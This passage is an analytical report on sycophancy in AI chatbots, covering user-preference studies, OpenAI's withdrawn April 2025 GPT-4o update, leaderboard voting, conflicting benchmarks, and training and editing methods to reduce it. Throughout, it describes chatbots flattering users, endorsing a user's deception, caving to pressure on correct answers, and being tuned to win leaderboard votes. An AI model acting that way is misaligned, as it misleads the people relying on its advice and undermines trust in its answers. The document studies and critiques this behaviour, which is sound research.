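The preference seems to have a limit, however. Besides their email experiment, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and stronger moderation of social media with one of the same four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although the researchers had instructed it to stay respectful. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary one. On one benchmark, the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. A developer who starts from an ordinary assistant may therefore gain little approval by adding sycophancy and lose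 some by removing it. With about 50 people per version, though, the study could have missed a small gain.

Users also dislike some kinds of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read conversations between a user and a chatbot instructed either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. The readers' ratings separated into three factors: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's viewpoint without questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation). The table shows how each factor correlated with readers' opinions of the chatbot in two samples of 291 and 295 people.

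| Opinion of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Intention to use it | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Quality of its information | −0.08, 0.00 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.26, 0.26 |

This is good evidence against the simple claim that people reward flattery. It gives less comfort about agreement, which readers did not hold against the chatbot at all. Agreement and obsequiousness also tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.49 in the second sample, so a dislike of flattery could hide a liking for agreement. The standard formula for separating two overlapping influences gives the link between agreement and trust when obsequiousness is held equal:

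(0.02 + 0.34 × 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49²) = 0.25

The figure falls to about 0.14 when excitement is also held constant. These are correlations between one reader's ratings, so they can't establish that agreement caused the trust. They suggest that a developer who followed user approval closely would remove the gushing and leave the uncritical agreement in place.

Rehani and colleagues point out that their participants were judging somebody else's conversation. Those readers easily recognised sycophancy. In the first sample, they gave the flattering chatbots an average of 4.09 out of 5 on the whole scale, compared with 2.70 for the challenging ones. People seem to notice sycophancy less when it is directed at them. Most of the students in the debugging experiment missed it, for example. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, notes the same problem in the *Science* study of personal conflicts,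 where participants found sycophantic and balanced replies equally neutral. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The measured wording makes it easy to mistake this endorsement of a deception for impartial advice.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who came to see AI's agreement as manipulation, stopped conversing with it, and used it only for practical tasks. This could distort a satisfaction score, because the score would no longer include their ratings of the AI's advice.

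### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of satisfaction measures favouring a sycophantic model is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that OpenAI released and withdrew within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later described the training and the review before launch in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

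OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

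An invented example shows how a small change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.2 higher than an agreeing answer, while the thumbs data score the agreeing answer 0.5 higher. With a weight of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on the thumbs data, the correction scores higher overall by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the agreeing answer scores higher by 0.01, and training starts to reward agreement instead.

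Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

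OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The evaluations and user responses were favourable, and OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

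OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its review, give more weight to testers' impressions, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training. It also promised users more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. Personalisation carries some risk, because when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models.

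The episode supports the third and fourth premises. OpenAI used user approval as a reward in training and then as a reason to launch. The reward probably helped cause the sycophancy, and the approval in testing failed to reveal it. The episode is weaker evidence that test users liked the sycophancy itself. OpenAI released no figures from the A/B tests, and the update changed several things at once, so people may have preferred the new model for other reasons. User feedback also helped expose the problem over the weekend, so the fault was partly that the company had tried to learn too little from its small trial.

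### How votes become a rating

Public leaderboards extend the same kind of comparison to many companies' models. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how the votes become ratings. The method is the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models also use, with a strength for each model in place of a score for each answer. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once, so two models can be ranked even if few visitors have compared them directly. For a single pair of models, the result on the scale used for chess ratings is

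rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(votes for A ÷ votes for B)

In the Chatbot Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, the winning answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable. When the answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one therefore won 58.9% of the time (28.4 ÷ (28.4 + 19.8)), which gives some idea of how much agreement could matter.

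Now suppose that models A and B are equally good and receive 1,000 votes. In 800 conversations their answers are equally agreeable, and the votes split 400 to 400. In the other 200, A agrees with the user more than B does and wins 118 to 82. A therefore wins 518 to 482 overall, which puts it about 12.5 points ahead. To tie, B would have to be better in other ways and win 418 of the 800 conversations where the two are equally agreeable. If A were more agreeable in every conversation, its lead would be about 63 points.

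The example assumes that users gave A the extra votes simply because it agreed with them. Many of their claims were valid, so A may have deserved part of its lead.

### What the leaderboards show

The leaderboard's operators have tried to separate the quality of an answer from its presentation. In 2024, Li and colleagues added features such as length to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γz)

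Here z is the difference between the lengths of the two answers divided by their sum, and γ is the advantage that length gives. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-word difference count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. They treated headings, bold text and lists similarly, and found that length mattered most. After they controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

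In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) then also adjusted for emojis and tone. An AI classifier sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which would give a model that was always very positive a 100-point lead over one that was always neutral. Adjusting for tone and style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's.

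This is evidence that cheerful answers win votes, but cheerfulness is not the same as sycophancy. The classifier was instructed to ignore the user's messages, so it could not detect whether an answer agreed with them. It would rate a friendly correction as positive and a flat endorsement of a false claim as neutral. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. The analysis is also observational, so cheerful answers may win because better models happen to write more cheerfully.

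Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study of Chatbot Arena votes measures sycophancy more directly, because they also judged whether each claim deserved agreement. The lean toward agreement was strongest for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. It was also stronger when more was at stake for the user, with a margin of 16.3 points compared with 7.8 when little was at stake. Yet answers that agreed inappropriately were only slightly more common among the winners than among the losers. The study also covers only the votes, so it doesn't show that any model owes its leaderboard position to sycophancy.

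A more direct test would be to add unwarranted agreement to the formula, as Li and colleagues did with length, and see which models fall in the ranking. Controlling for all agreement would penalise models for accepting true claims. An even better test would be to enter the same model in a leaderboard twice, once with instructions to agree more, and let visitors vote without knowing which was which. No known study has done either.

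The evidence that developers tune models for the leaderboard is clearer. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and they changed their policies as a result. The model's later fall after the adjustment for tone fits the suspicion that Meta had tuned the model's manner, though the customisation may also have improved other things.

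If this pressure were strong and unopposed, one might expect models to have become steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann compared models by release date and found that all of them gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but the upward trend since 2024 was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Developers may have been working against the pressure, or models may already agree about as much as users want, as the ratings in Naveed and Fain's study suggest. The second explanation fits a narrower claim by Cheng et al. (2026) that user preference gives companies little incentive to reduce sycophancy. If that explanation is right, satisfaction scores do more to maintain sycophancy than to increase it.

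### The case for counting satisfaction

Satisfaction ratings still capture information that tests with an answer key miss. Users can tell whether an answer addressed their question, whether they could follow it and whether the code ran. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Even in a presentation on problems with leaderboards, Singh, Nan and colleagues maintain that evaluation by large numbers of users can provide a valuable signal if it is done right. A developer who ignored approval altogether could produce an accurate assistant that people find tiresome and rarely use.

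A related defence is that users eventually disapprove of an assistant that gives bad advice, so a company that measures satisfaction over months will discourage such advice. This is plausible where mistakes show up quickly and have an obvious cause, such as a program that crashes. It is less convincing when a friendship cools after the assistant supported the user's refusal to apologise. The user may never learn that a different answer would have helped, and could blame the friend. In the three-week experiment described earlier, people who used the sycophantic chatbot grew more inclined to turn to it for personal advice, so three weeks were evidently too short for disapproval to set in. A company could ask users to rate advice again once they know the outcome, but many will have forgotten what the assistant told them.

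According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun and Wang (2025) recommend designing assistants for trust instead of for the most positive feedback. That would help only if people trusted assistants for good reasons. Participants in the *Science* study trusted the sycophantic replies more, so a benchmark that asked users how much they trust a model could also reward sycophancy.

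### Two tests that disagree

Dedicated sycophancy tests don't rely on users' approval, but their results can conflict. Ye and colleagues point out that the benchmark SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranks Gemini as the least.

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions in mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. The weakest of the four types of objection only contradicted the answer, the second added a claim of expertise, the third also gave a justification, and the strongest also included an invented citation. The researchers counted a change of answer as sycophancy whether it went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

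Gemini changed its answer in 62.47% of cases, the highest rate of the three models. It changed from right to wrong in only 9.25% of cases, the lowest rate of the three, and from wrong to right in 53.2%. Some of these changes may have been justified, the objection *FIGS* raises, and others may have been concessions to pressure alone. SycEval also does not detect when a model keeps its correct answer but praises the user's bad argument.

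*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, a benchmark for sycophancy in personal advice. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the favourable self-image that people try to maintain around others, and counts an answer as sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much. The researchers compared eight models with people on 3,027 requests for advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60% for people. One user had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding and asked how to become more fearless. A human reply defended fear as useful, while GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence.

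Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest average across the four behaviours measured on these requests, at 61%, while GPT-4o was among the highest, at 83–84%. Part of the reversal could come from comparing two different models, since Gemini 1.5 Flash is smaller and faster than the Gemini 1.5 Pro in SycEval. Most of it is probably because the tests measure different skills. A developer can train a model to hold to a correct dosage under pressure without training it to tell someone that they treated a friend badly. OpenAI said it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, for example, but Ye and colleagues report that the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

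Gemini's good result on ELEPHANT has a further weakness. Cheng and colleagues also asked the models for a one-word verdict on 4,000 forum posts, half by people the forum had blamed and half by people it had cleared.

| Model | Blamed posters the model also blamed | Cleared posters the model blamed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82% | 47% | 35 points |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 5% | 43 points |

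Gemini excused far fewer people who had behaved badly than GPT-4o did, but it also condemned nearly half of those who had not. GPT-4o was too lenient, but it distinguished the two groups better. A benchmark that counted only undeserved approval would favour Gemini, and a developer could improve a model's score by making it disapprove of everyone.

### What a better evaluation would score

The most useful single measure would be the accuracy of the person and the model together. Suppose 100 people tackle a problem, and 60 of them start with the right answer. An assistant that agrees with everyone leaves 60 right. Another assistant corrects 20 of the 40 who are wrong but persuades three of the 60 to abandon the right answer, which leaves 77 right. Both assistants could get the same score on a test that involves no users. Evaluators should also include people who work alone, as Conlon and Schwardmann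 did, to find out whether the assistant helps at all. But such trials need many participants and a task with a checkable result.

Benchmarks need to score the correction of false premises separately, because an assistant can answer every direct question accurately and still build on a user's mistake. Graders also have to judge the substance of each correction. When Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to challenge users' framing, its score on the ELEPHANT benchmark improved significantly, but many of its challenges were superficial and less helpful than the ones humans gave.

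A third score should cover the acceptance of valid corrections, since stubbornness would otherwise look like a cure. The two can be combined:

discernment = share of valid corrections accepted − share of unsupported objections accepted

A model that accepts every correction and objection scores 100 − 100 = 0, and one that accepts none also scores 0. A model that accepts 85% of valid corrections and 10% of unsupported objections scores 85 − 10 = 75. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built applies a similar principle to single answers. It first checks whether the user's claim is valid, then flags the answer if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a separate fault and does not trigger this flag. The grader's labels matched the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 answers.

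These tests should resemble ordinary use. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduces SYCON Bench, which lets models write freely and applies pressure over several turns. Ye and colleagues cite data from Anthropic in which Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of the others. The way evaluators access a model may also matter. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applied ELEPHANT to four companies' models through both their chat websites and the programming interfaces that most benchmarks use. A low score through one may not hold for the other.

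For creative and strategic work, an evaluation should also measure the range of alternatives an assistant offers. Counting suggestions would reward padding, so judges would have to decide which ones are workable and substantially different from the user's idea. The evaluator should also compare the suggestions different users receive, to detect whether the assistant offers everyone the same ones.

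## Ways to reduce sycophancy and what they cost

The most obvious remedy for sycophancy is to make a model give way less often, but a model that gives way less often can also be wrong more often. When a user disputes an answer and one side is right, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Model yields | Model holds |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | It corrects its mistake | It rejects a valid correction |
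| User is wrong | It gives up a correct answer | It keeps a correct answer |

A remedy for sycophancy overcorrects when it makes a model reject valid corrections as well as mistaken ones. In an invented example, users object 100 times, and 60 of the objections are valid. The next table compares a model with two retrained versions.

| Version | Yields to valid objections (of 60) | Yields to mistaken objections (of 40) | Yielding rate | Right answers at the end |
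|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 20 | 74% | 74 |
| Stubborn | 24 | 8 | 32% | 56 |
| Discerning | 54 | 8 | 62% | 86 |

The stubborn version has by far the lowest yielding rate but also the fewest right answers. It would do better than the original only if fewer than 37.5% of objections were valid. The trade-off also appears in real results from SycEval, where Gemini went from wrong to right far more often than from right to wrong. A version that never changed its answer would have lost more right answers than it saved.

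### Training a model to tell pressure from evidence

In 2023, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic examples, made from public language tasks, in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the correct answer. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues call this approach promising in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), but say it carries over poorly to other forms of pressure. The training also teaches a model to ignore opinions without teaching it when to change its answer.

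Mohsin and colleagues tried to teach both by setting two requirements. Pressure independence means that pressure makes no difference when the evidence stays the same:

P(answer given pressure, evidence, question) = P(answer given evidence, question)

Evidence responsiveness means the model answers differently when the evidence points the other way, even under the same pressure. A model that never changes its answer would meet the independence requirement but not the responsiveness one.

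The researchers built 800 groups of training examples on mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. Each group had one question and two opposing sets of evidence. For a question about universal basic income, one set included a Finnish trial in which recipients kept working, and the other included an estimate that such schemes cut the labour supply by 10–15%. A model first answered from each set without pressure from a user. The researchers then added a user who argued for basic income as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. The hardest case was a laureate whose claim contradicted the evidence.

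A separate language model scored the new answers by estimating whether each one followed from or contradicted the unpressured answer to the same evidence. The reward had five parts, and the researchers removed each in turn while training Llama 3.1 8B.

| Part of the reward | How it scores an answer | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 minus the probability that it contradicts the unpressured answer | Answers shifted about five times as much under pressure |
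| Context fidelity | Probability that it follows from the unpressured answer | The fidelity score fell by about half |
| Position consistency | Probability that it follows minus probability that it contradicts, only when the evidence opposes the user | Answers to opposed evidence differed 42% less |
| Agreement penalty | Subtracts points for hedging and for matching the user's opinion | The agreement score rose from 0 to 0.29 |
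| Factual correctness | Same formula as context fidelity, for mathematics and physics only | The fidelity score fell by 17% |

For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the four) ÷ standard deviation of the four rewards

If the rewards are 3, 1, 1 and −1, the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the best answer becomes more likely and the worst less likely. If all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing. An early version of the training ran into this problem when the model drifted toward short, evasive replies that all scored about the same. The researchers then gave no reward for replies under 60 words and held the model closer to its starting point.

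The gains were small on their own test, where the models had rarely given way before and had little room to improve. Across seven models, the share of answers in which the model kept its stance under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinions. On questions from Sharma and colleagues' collection, where the user suggests a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested. This is more impressive because the training included no such questions. Still, all five remained sycophantic on more than half of them.

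Mohsin and colleagues also report that the models offered less unwarranted validation in personal advice but accepted the user's framing as often as before. A model can learn to resist appeals to authority and still base its answer on a false premise.

Some of their other measures are hard to interpret. In a check with artificial answers, a simulated model that always agreed scored 0.748 on "context faithfulness", where higher is supposed to be better, while one that never gave way scored 0.001. The share of answers that kept their stance is easier to trust.

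The training could overcorrect in several ways. It rewards a model for staying close to the answer it gave without pressure, even if that answer was wrong. In mathematics and physics, two opposed sets of evidence can't both lead to the right answer, so the training also rewards the model for following bad evidence, which could make it easier to mislead with an invented citation. Ignoring authority entirely also goes too far when the authority is real, because a doctor's opinion about a diagnosis is some evidence. The penalty for agreement applies even when the evidence supports the user, but it seems to have done little harm there, since the trained Llama 3.1 kept its evidence-based stance at least 97% of the time in those cases.

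Showing a model good answers did not work on its own. Before the reward training, the researchers fine-tuned the models only on answers given without pressure. After this step, Llama 3.1 kept its stance on opinion questions under the strongest pressure 74.1% of the time, down from 88.7% before any training.

### Changing the model more directly

Other methods target the parts of a model that produce sycophancy. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived can only be applied if sycophantic answers can be detected. CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes how Papadatos and Freedman detect them with a linear probe, the kind of classifier described earlier. The probe measures signs of sycophancy inside the reward model, and training then penalises the answers it flags. *From yes-men to truth-tellers* (2024) instead retrained only the components that most affected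 sycophancy. According to Mohsin and colleagues, about 4% of the model's attention heads, which control how it draws on earlier text, significantly influenced sycophantic answers. Tuning these worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning while changing roughly one eightieth as many parameters.

It is also possible to edit a model without retraining it. Gazzetta's *Μεταπτυχιακός φοιτητής βρήκε τρόπο να περιορίσει τα ψέματα και την κολακεία* reports on a method by Gabriel Perin of the University of São Paulo and researchers at Google. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's sycophancy score from 92 to 15 out of 100, while general knowledge and mathematics held up well. Sycophancy was more stubborn than malicious answers, whose score fell from 95 to below 1. Too strong an edit can make the model's replies incoherent. Another recent method comes from de la Loza and Madisetti, whose September 2026 paper in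 *ACM AI Letters* is the work behind Coirault (2026), in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*

A low score after such an edit doesn't show whether the model still accepts valid corrections. The model may still do so, since Vennemeyer and colleagues changed how often a model agreed with false claims while barely affecting its agreement with true ones. The two effects were less clearly separated in Llama.

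### Leaving the research to AI agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy and deception. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tested them on small open models. According to Anthropic, the agents improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten failures without reducing the models' capabilities. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

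Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on the same benchmarks, and their methods did less well than the agents'. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap, while the researchers closed 20%. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The work built on an earlier agent, which Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used in *A3* to reduce sycophancy, political bias and other failures.

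Given these results, developers can probably reduce almost any form of sycophancy they can measure, so the choice of measure matters more. If a benchmark counts only how often a model gives in to the user, an agent could score well by producing the stubborn version in the table above. A second benchmark with the same flaw would not reveal the problem, and neither would ordinary capability tests, in which no user corrects the model.

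### Stating how uncertain an answer is

An assistant can also keep its answer but warn the user that the answer may be wrong. Models can give a confidence figure, but a user's suggestion may affect this figure as well as the answer. Sicilia and colleagues developed a method called SyRoUP to account for this effect.

It extends Platt scaling, a standard way of turning a model's raw confidence into a probability that its answer is correct. The raw confidence Z might come from the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. From a small set of questions with known answers, Platt scaling finds the numbers α and β that best fit

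log[P ÷ (1 − P)] = αZ + β

SyRoUP adds a correction for what the user did:

log[P ÷ (1 − P)] = (α + c)Z + (β + d)

The values of c and d depend on whether the user made no suggestion, made one without stating any confidence, or made one and claimed to be about 20% or 80% sure. In an invented example where α = 1, β = 0 and an answer has Z = 1, the ordinary formula gives a 73% chance that the answer is correct. If past answers were less reliable after an unsure user's suggestion, the fit might give c = −0.4 and d = −0.8, which would lower the chance to 45%.

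Sicilia and colleagues measured how much of the variation in correctness each method explained. On the forecasting task, with confidence taken from the model's word probabilities, Platt scaling explained none of it and SyRoUP explained 5.0% when users' stated confidence matched how often they were right. When it did not match, SyRoUP explained only 0.2%. SyRoUP did better on factual questions when every suggestion was correct, at 13.1% compared with 2.0%. Even then, most of the variation was unexplained, so the estimate is only a weak warning that an answer may be wrong.

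SyRoUP doesn't change the model's answer, so it can't make a model reject a valid correction. But it helps only if people act on the warning. In a small test, showing a model's own stated confidence seemed to make explanations based on a user's wrong suggestion less persuasive, but the effect was not statistically significant.

### Offering alternatives and counterarguments

The Brookings briefing also recommends assistants that challenge flawed input and offer other perspectives. The experiments described earlier only partly support this. In the number game, a chatbot that deliberately contradicted people's guesses lowered their confidence, but far fewer of them found the rule than people who were given random examples. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to challenge users' framing, many of its challenges were superficial.

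Automatic objections also take time to answer, and users may learn to skip them. An assistant could instead object only when it finds a specific problem, and otherwise offer an alternative without claiming the user is wrong. This should lower the risk of overcorrection, because a user with good reasons for a plan can ignore the alternative. No known trial has compared the two designs in ordinary work.

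### What users can do

Based on their findings, Yang and colleagues advise users to ask a question without suggesting an answer, or to ask the model to compare several answers without saying which one they prefer. The only remedy they tested directly was letting the model reason for longer. Their advice is still sensible, because a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy and most of the model's lasting concessions began at the user's first objection.

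When users withhold an opinion that is right, the model loses a useful hint. The users don't lose much, because they already have the right answer, and if the model reaches a different one, the disagreement shows them where to check. Users should still supply facts the model can't know, such as a client's budget.

Splitting a hard problem into steps that are easy to check should also help. Yang and colleagues found that models gave in to a user's claim much less often when a single clue could refute it than when refuting it took many. But they did not test whether people can split problems this way, and someone who can has often already solved much of the problem.

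Brookings recommends that users state how confident they are. It bases this advice on experiments by Sicilia and colleagues, in which the benefit was small and inconsistent. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the forecasting task when every suggestion was wrong.

| Model | Suggestion alone | With "about 20% sure" added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 47.5 |
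| Mistral 7B | 39.2 | 42.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 38.5 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 21.0 | 17.4 |

When the user admitted doubt, the two larger models did slightly better and the smaller ones slightly worse. On factual questions, admitting doubt reduced the loss by at most 2.3 points. Leaving out the suggestion would have avoided the whole loss. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond better to a user's doubts.

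For questions with no correct answer, Yang and colleagues advise asking for evidence and competing arguments instead of a verdict. They did not test this either, but prompts to consider alternatives helped the models in Jhaveri and colleagues' version of the number task. Asking for the best case on each side is probably safer than demanding brutal criticism, which can lead a model to cast doubt on a real finding, as it did in Balani and Panda's experiment.

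Several other tips have less evidence to support them. daily.dev, summarising Stanford's account of the *Science* study, notes that telling a model to begin with "wait a minute" can reduce sycophancy. Jacobs, in *Your AI assistant isn't confused, it just wants to agree with you*, reports reductions of up to 63% from a group of methods that includes rephrasing a question in the third person. That is the best result for the whole group, so it is weak evidence of what a typical user would gain from rephrasing.

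In The Indian Express' *Why AI chatbots change their answers when you ask ‘Are you sure?’*, the technologist Randal Olson recommends telling a chatbot to challenge your assumptions. He also recommends explaining your values and how you make decisions, so that it has something to reason against. Sharing this information could backfire, because in Jain and colleagues' experiment, a short profile of the user made three of five models more sycophantic.

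Choosing a different model may reduce sycophancy more than any change of wording. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's personal choice in 38.6% of conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 99.5%. When users insisted on an exact value for something nobody had measured, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted it 35.6% of the time. A low rate of endorsing personal choices isn't always better, because many of those choices were reasonable.

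### What developers now measure

OpenAI has tracked sycophancy as a behavioural problem since the GPT-4o episode, according to Centrum.cz's *„No přesně!“ Proč AI nadšeně souhlasí*. BNT's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a translation of a November 2026 article from the German broadcaster BR, reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic also measure it. In Google's own tests, the newest Gemini model falls short of the score Google associates with a well-balanced system. Aiming for balance is sounder than minimising agreement, provided the test also counts unwarranted disagreement as a failure.

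Outside tests suggest that progress has been uneven. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis that reran prompts for 50 known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them. Only three had become more pronounced, including approval of users' preferences. Conlon and Schwardmann had found a rise too small to be statistically significant, so the trend may depend on what researchers ask.

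Models can also give in to users on factual questions. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports on a study by University College London for UNESCO, in which every model tested eventually gave up some correct facts about the climate. The models answered simple questions correctly about 90% of the time, but repeated objections lowered their accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points, far worse than the 1.3% that Yang and colleagues found for well-established facts. Differences in the questions, the models and the number of objections could all have contributed to the gap.

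By contrast, chatbots challenged users in nine out of ten cases in a study from Würzburg, Germany, that BNT describes. The researchers wrote 192 questions in which a user justified manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour and asked for approval. Some chatbots still agreed with the user in grey areas, such as white lies to a partner. Each test was a single exchange with a model at least a year old, so the study can't show how current models behave in a long conversation.

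Developers who reduce sycophancy too much also risk losing users. People in Naveed and Fain's experiment found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying. Participants in the *Science* study were more likely to want to use the sycophantic chatbot again, which its researchers call a "perverse incentive", according to The Indian Express' *Why AI that says ‘you’re right’ could be dangerous*. If a user leaves for a more flattering competitor, the less sycophantic assistant can no longer correct them. A developer can reduce this risk by changing what the assistant endorses but keeping its tone friendly, since tone made no significant difference to the harm in the *Science* study. The warmth-training experiment suggests that the developer would then have to check that the friendly tone had not made the assistant too agreeable again.

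### Disclosure, audits and worker training

That incentive is the main argument for outside rules. Stanford University (2026) reports that the *Science* study's researchers want policymakers as well as developers to act. Brookings proposes that companies publish measures of their systems' bias, uncertainty and sycophancy in terms that non-experts can understand. Independent auditors would check the systems regularly, and companies that report openly and fix problems could earn tax incentives, grants or faster regulatory approval. The results would eventually go into a national database.

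These remain proposals. The briefing builds on two American bills from 2024, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act and the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act. Congress passed neither, and both lapsed when its term ended in January 2025. Early that year, President Trump also replaced President Biden's executive order on AI safety with one that emphasised removing barriers to innovation.

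Disclosure would help most if every company had to report the same tests. SycEval and ELEPHANT put Gemini models at opposite ends of their rankings, so a company free to choose its test could publish whichever result looked better. Companies should also report how often their models accept valid corrections. Otherwise, a rule meant to reduce sycophancy could reward models that stick to wrong answers. Auditors would face the same problem, and experts disagree over what counts as sycophantic. A database could show whether models improve over time, but only if the tests stayed the same and developers did not train their models to pass them.

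The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that telling people they were talking to an AI did not reduce the influence of sycophantic replies. More specific information, such as a published sycophancy score or a warning that the assistant endorses most personal choices, might work better because it would give users a reason to discount the assistant's approval. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to spiral into a false belief, though some still did.

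Brookings also wants workforce programmes to teach people to recognise when an assistant is uncertain or is reinforcing their biases. Such training is clearly needed, as most students in the debugging experiment did not notice the sycophancy. But no known trial has tested whether it improves people's work, and it could also overcorrect, since a worker who learns to distrust every agreeable answer will waste time checking good advice. A useful trial would give trained and untrained workers a mixture of right and wrong advice and measure how often they accept each.
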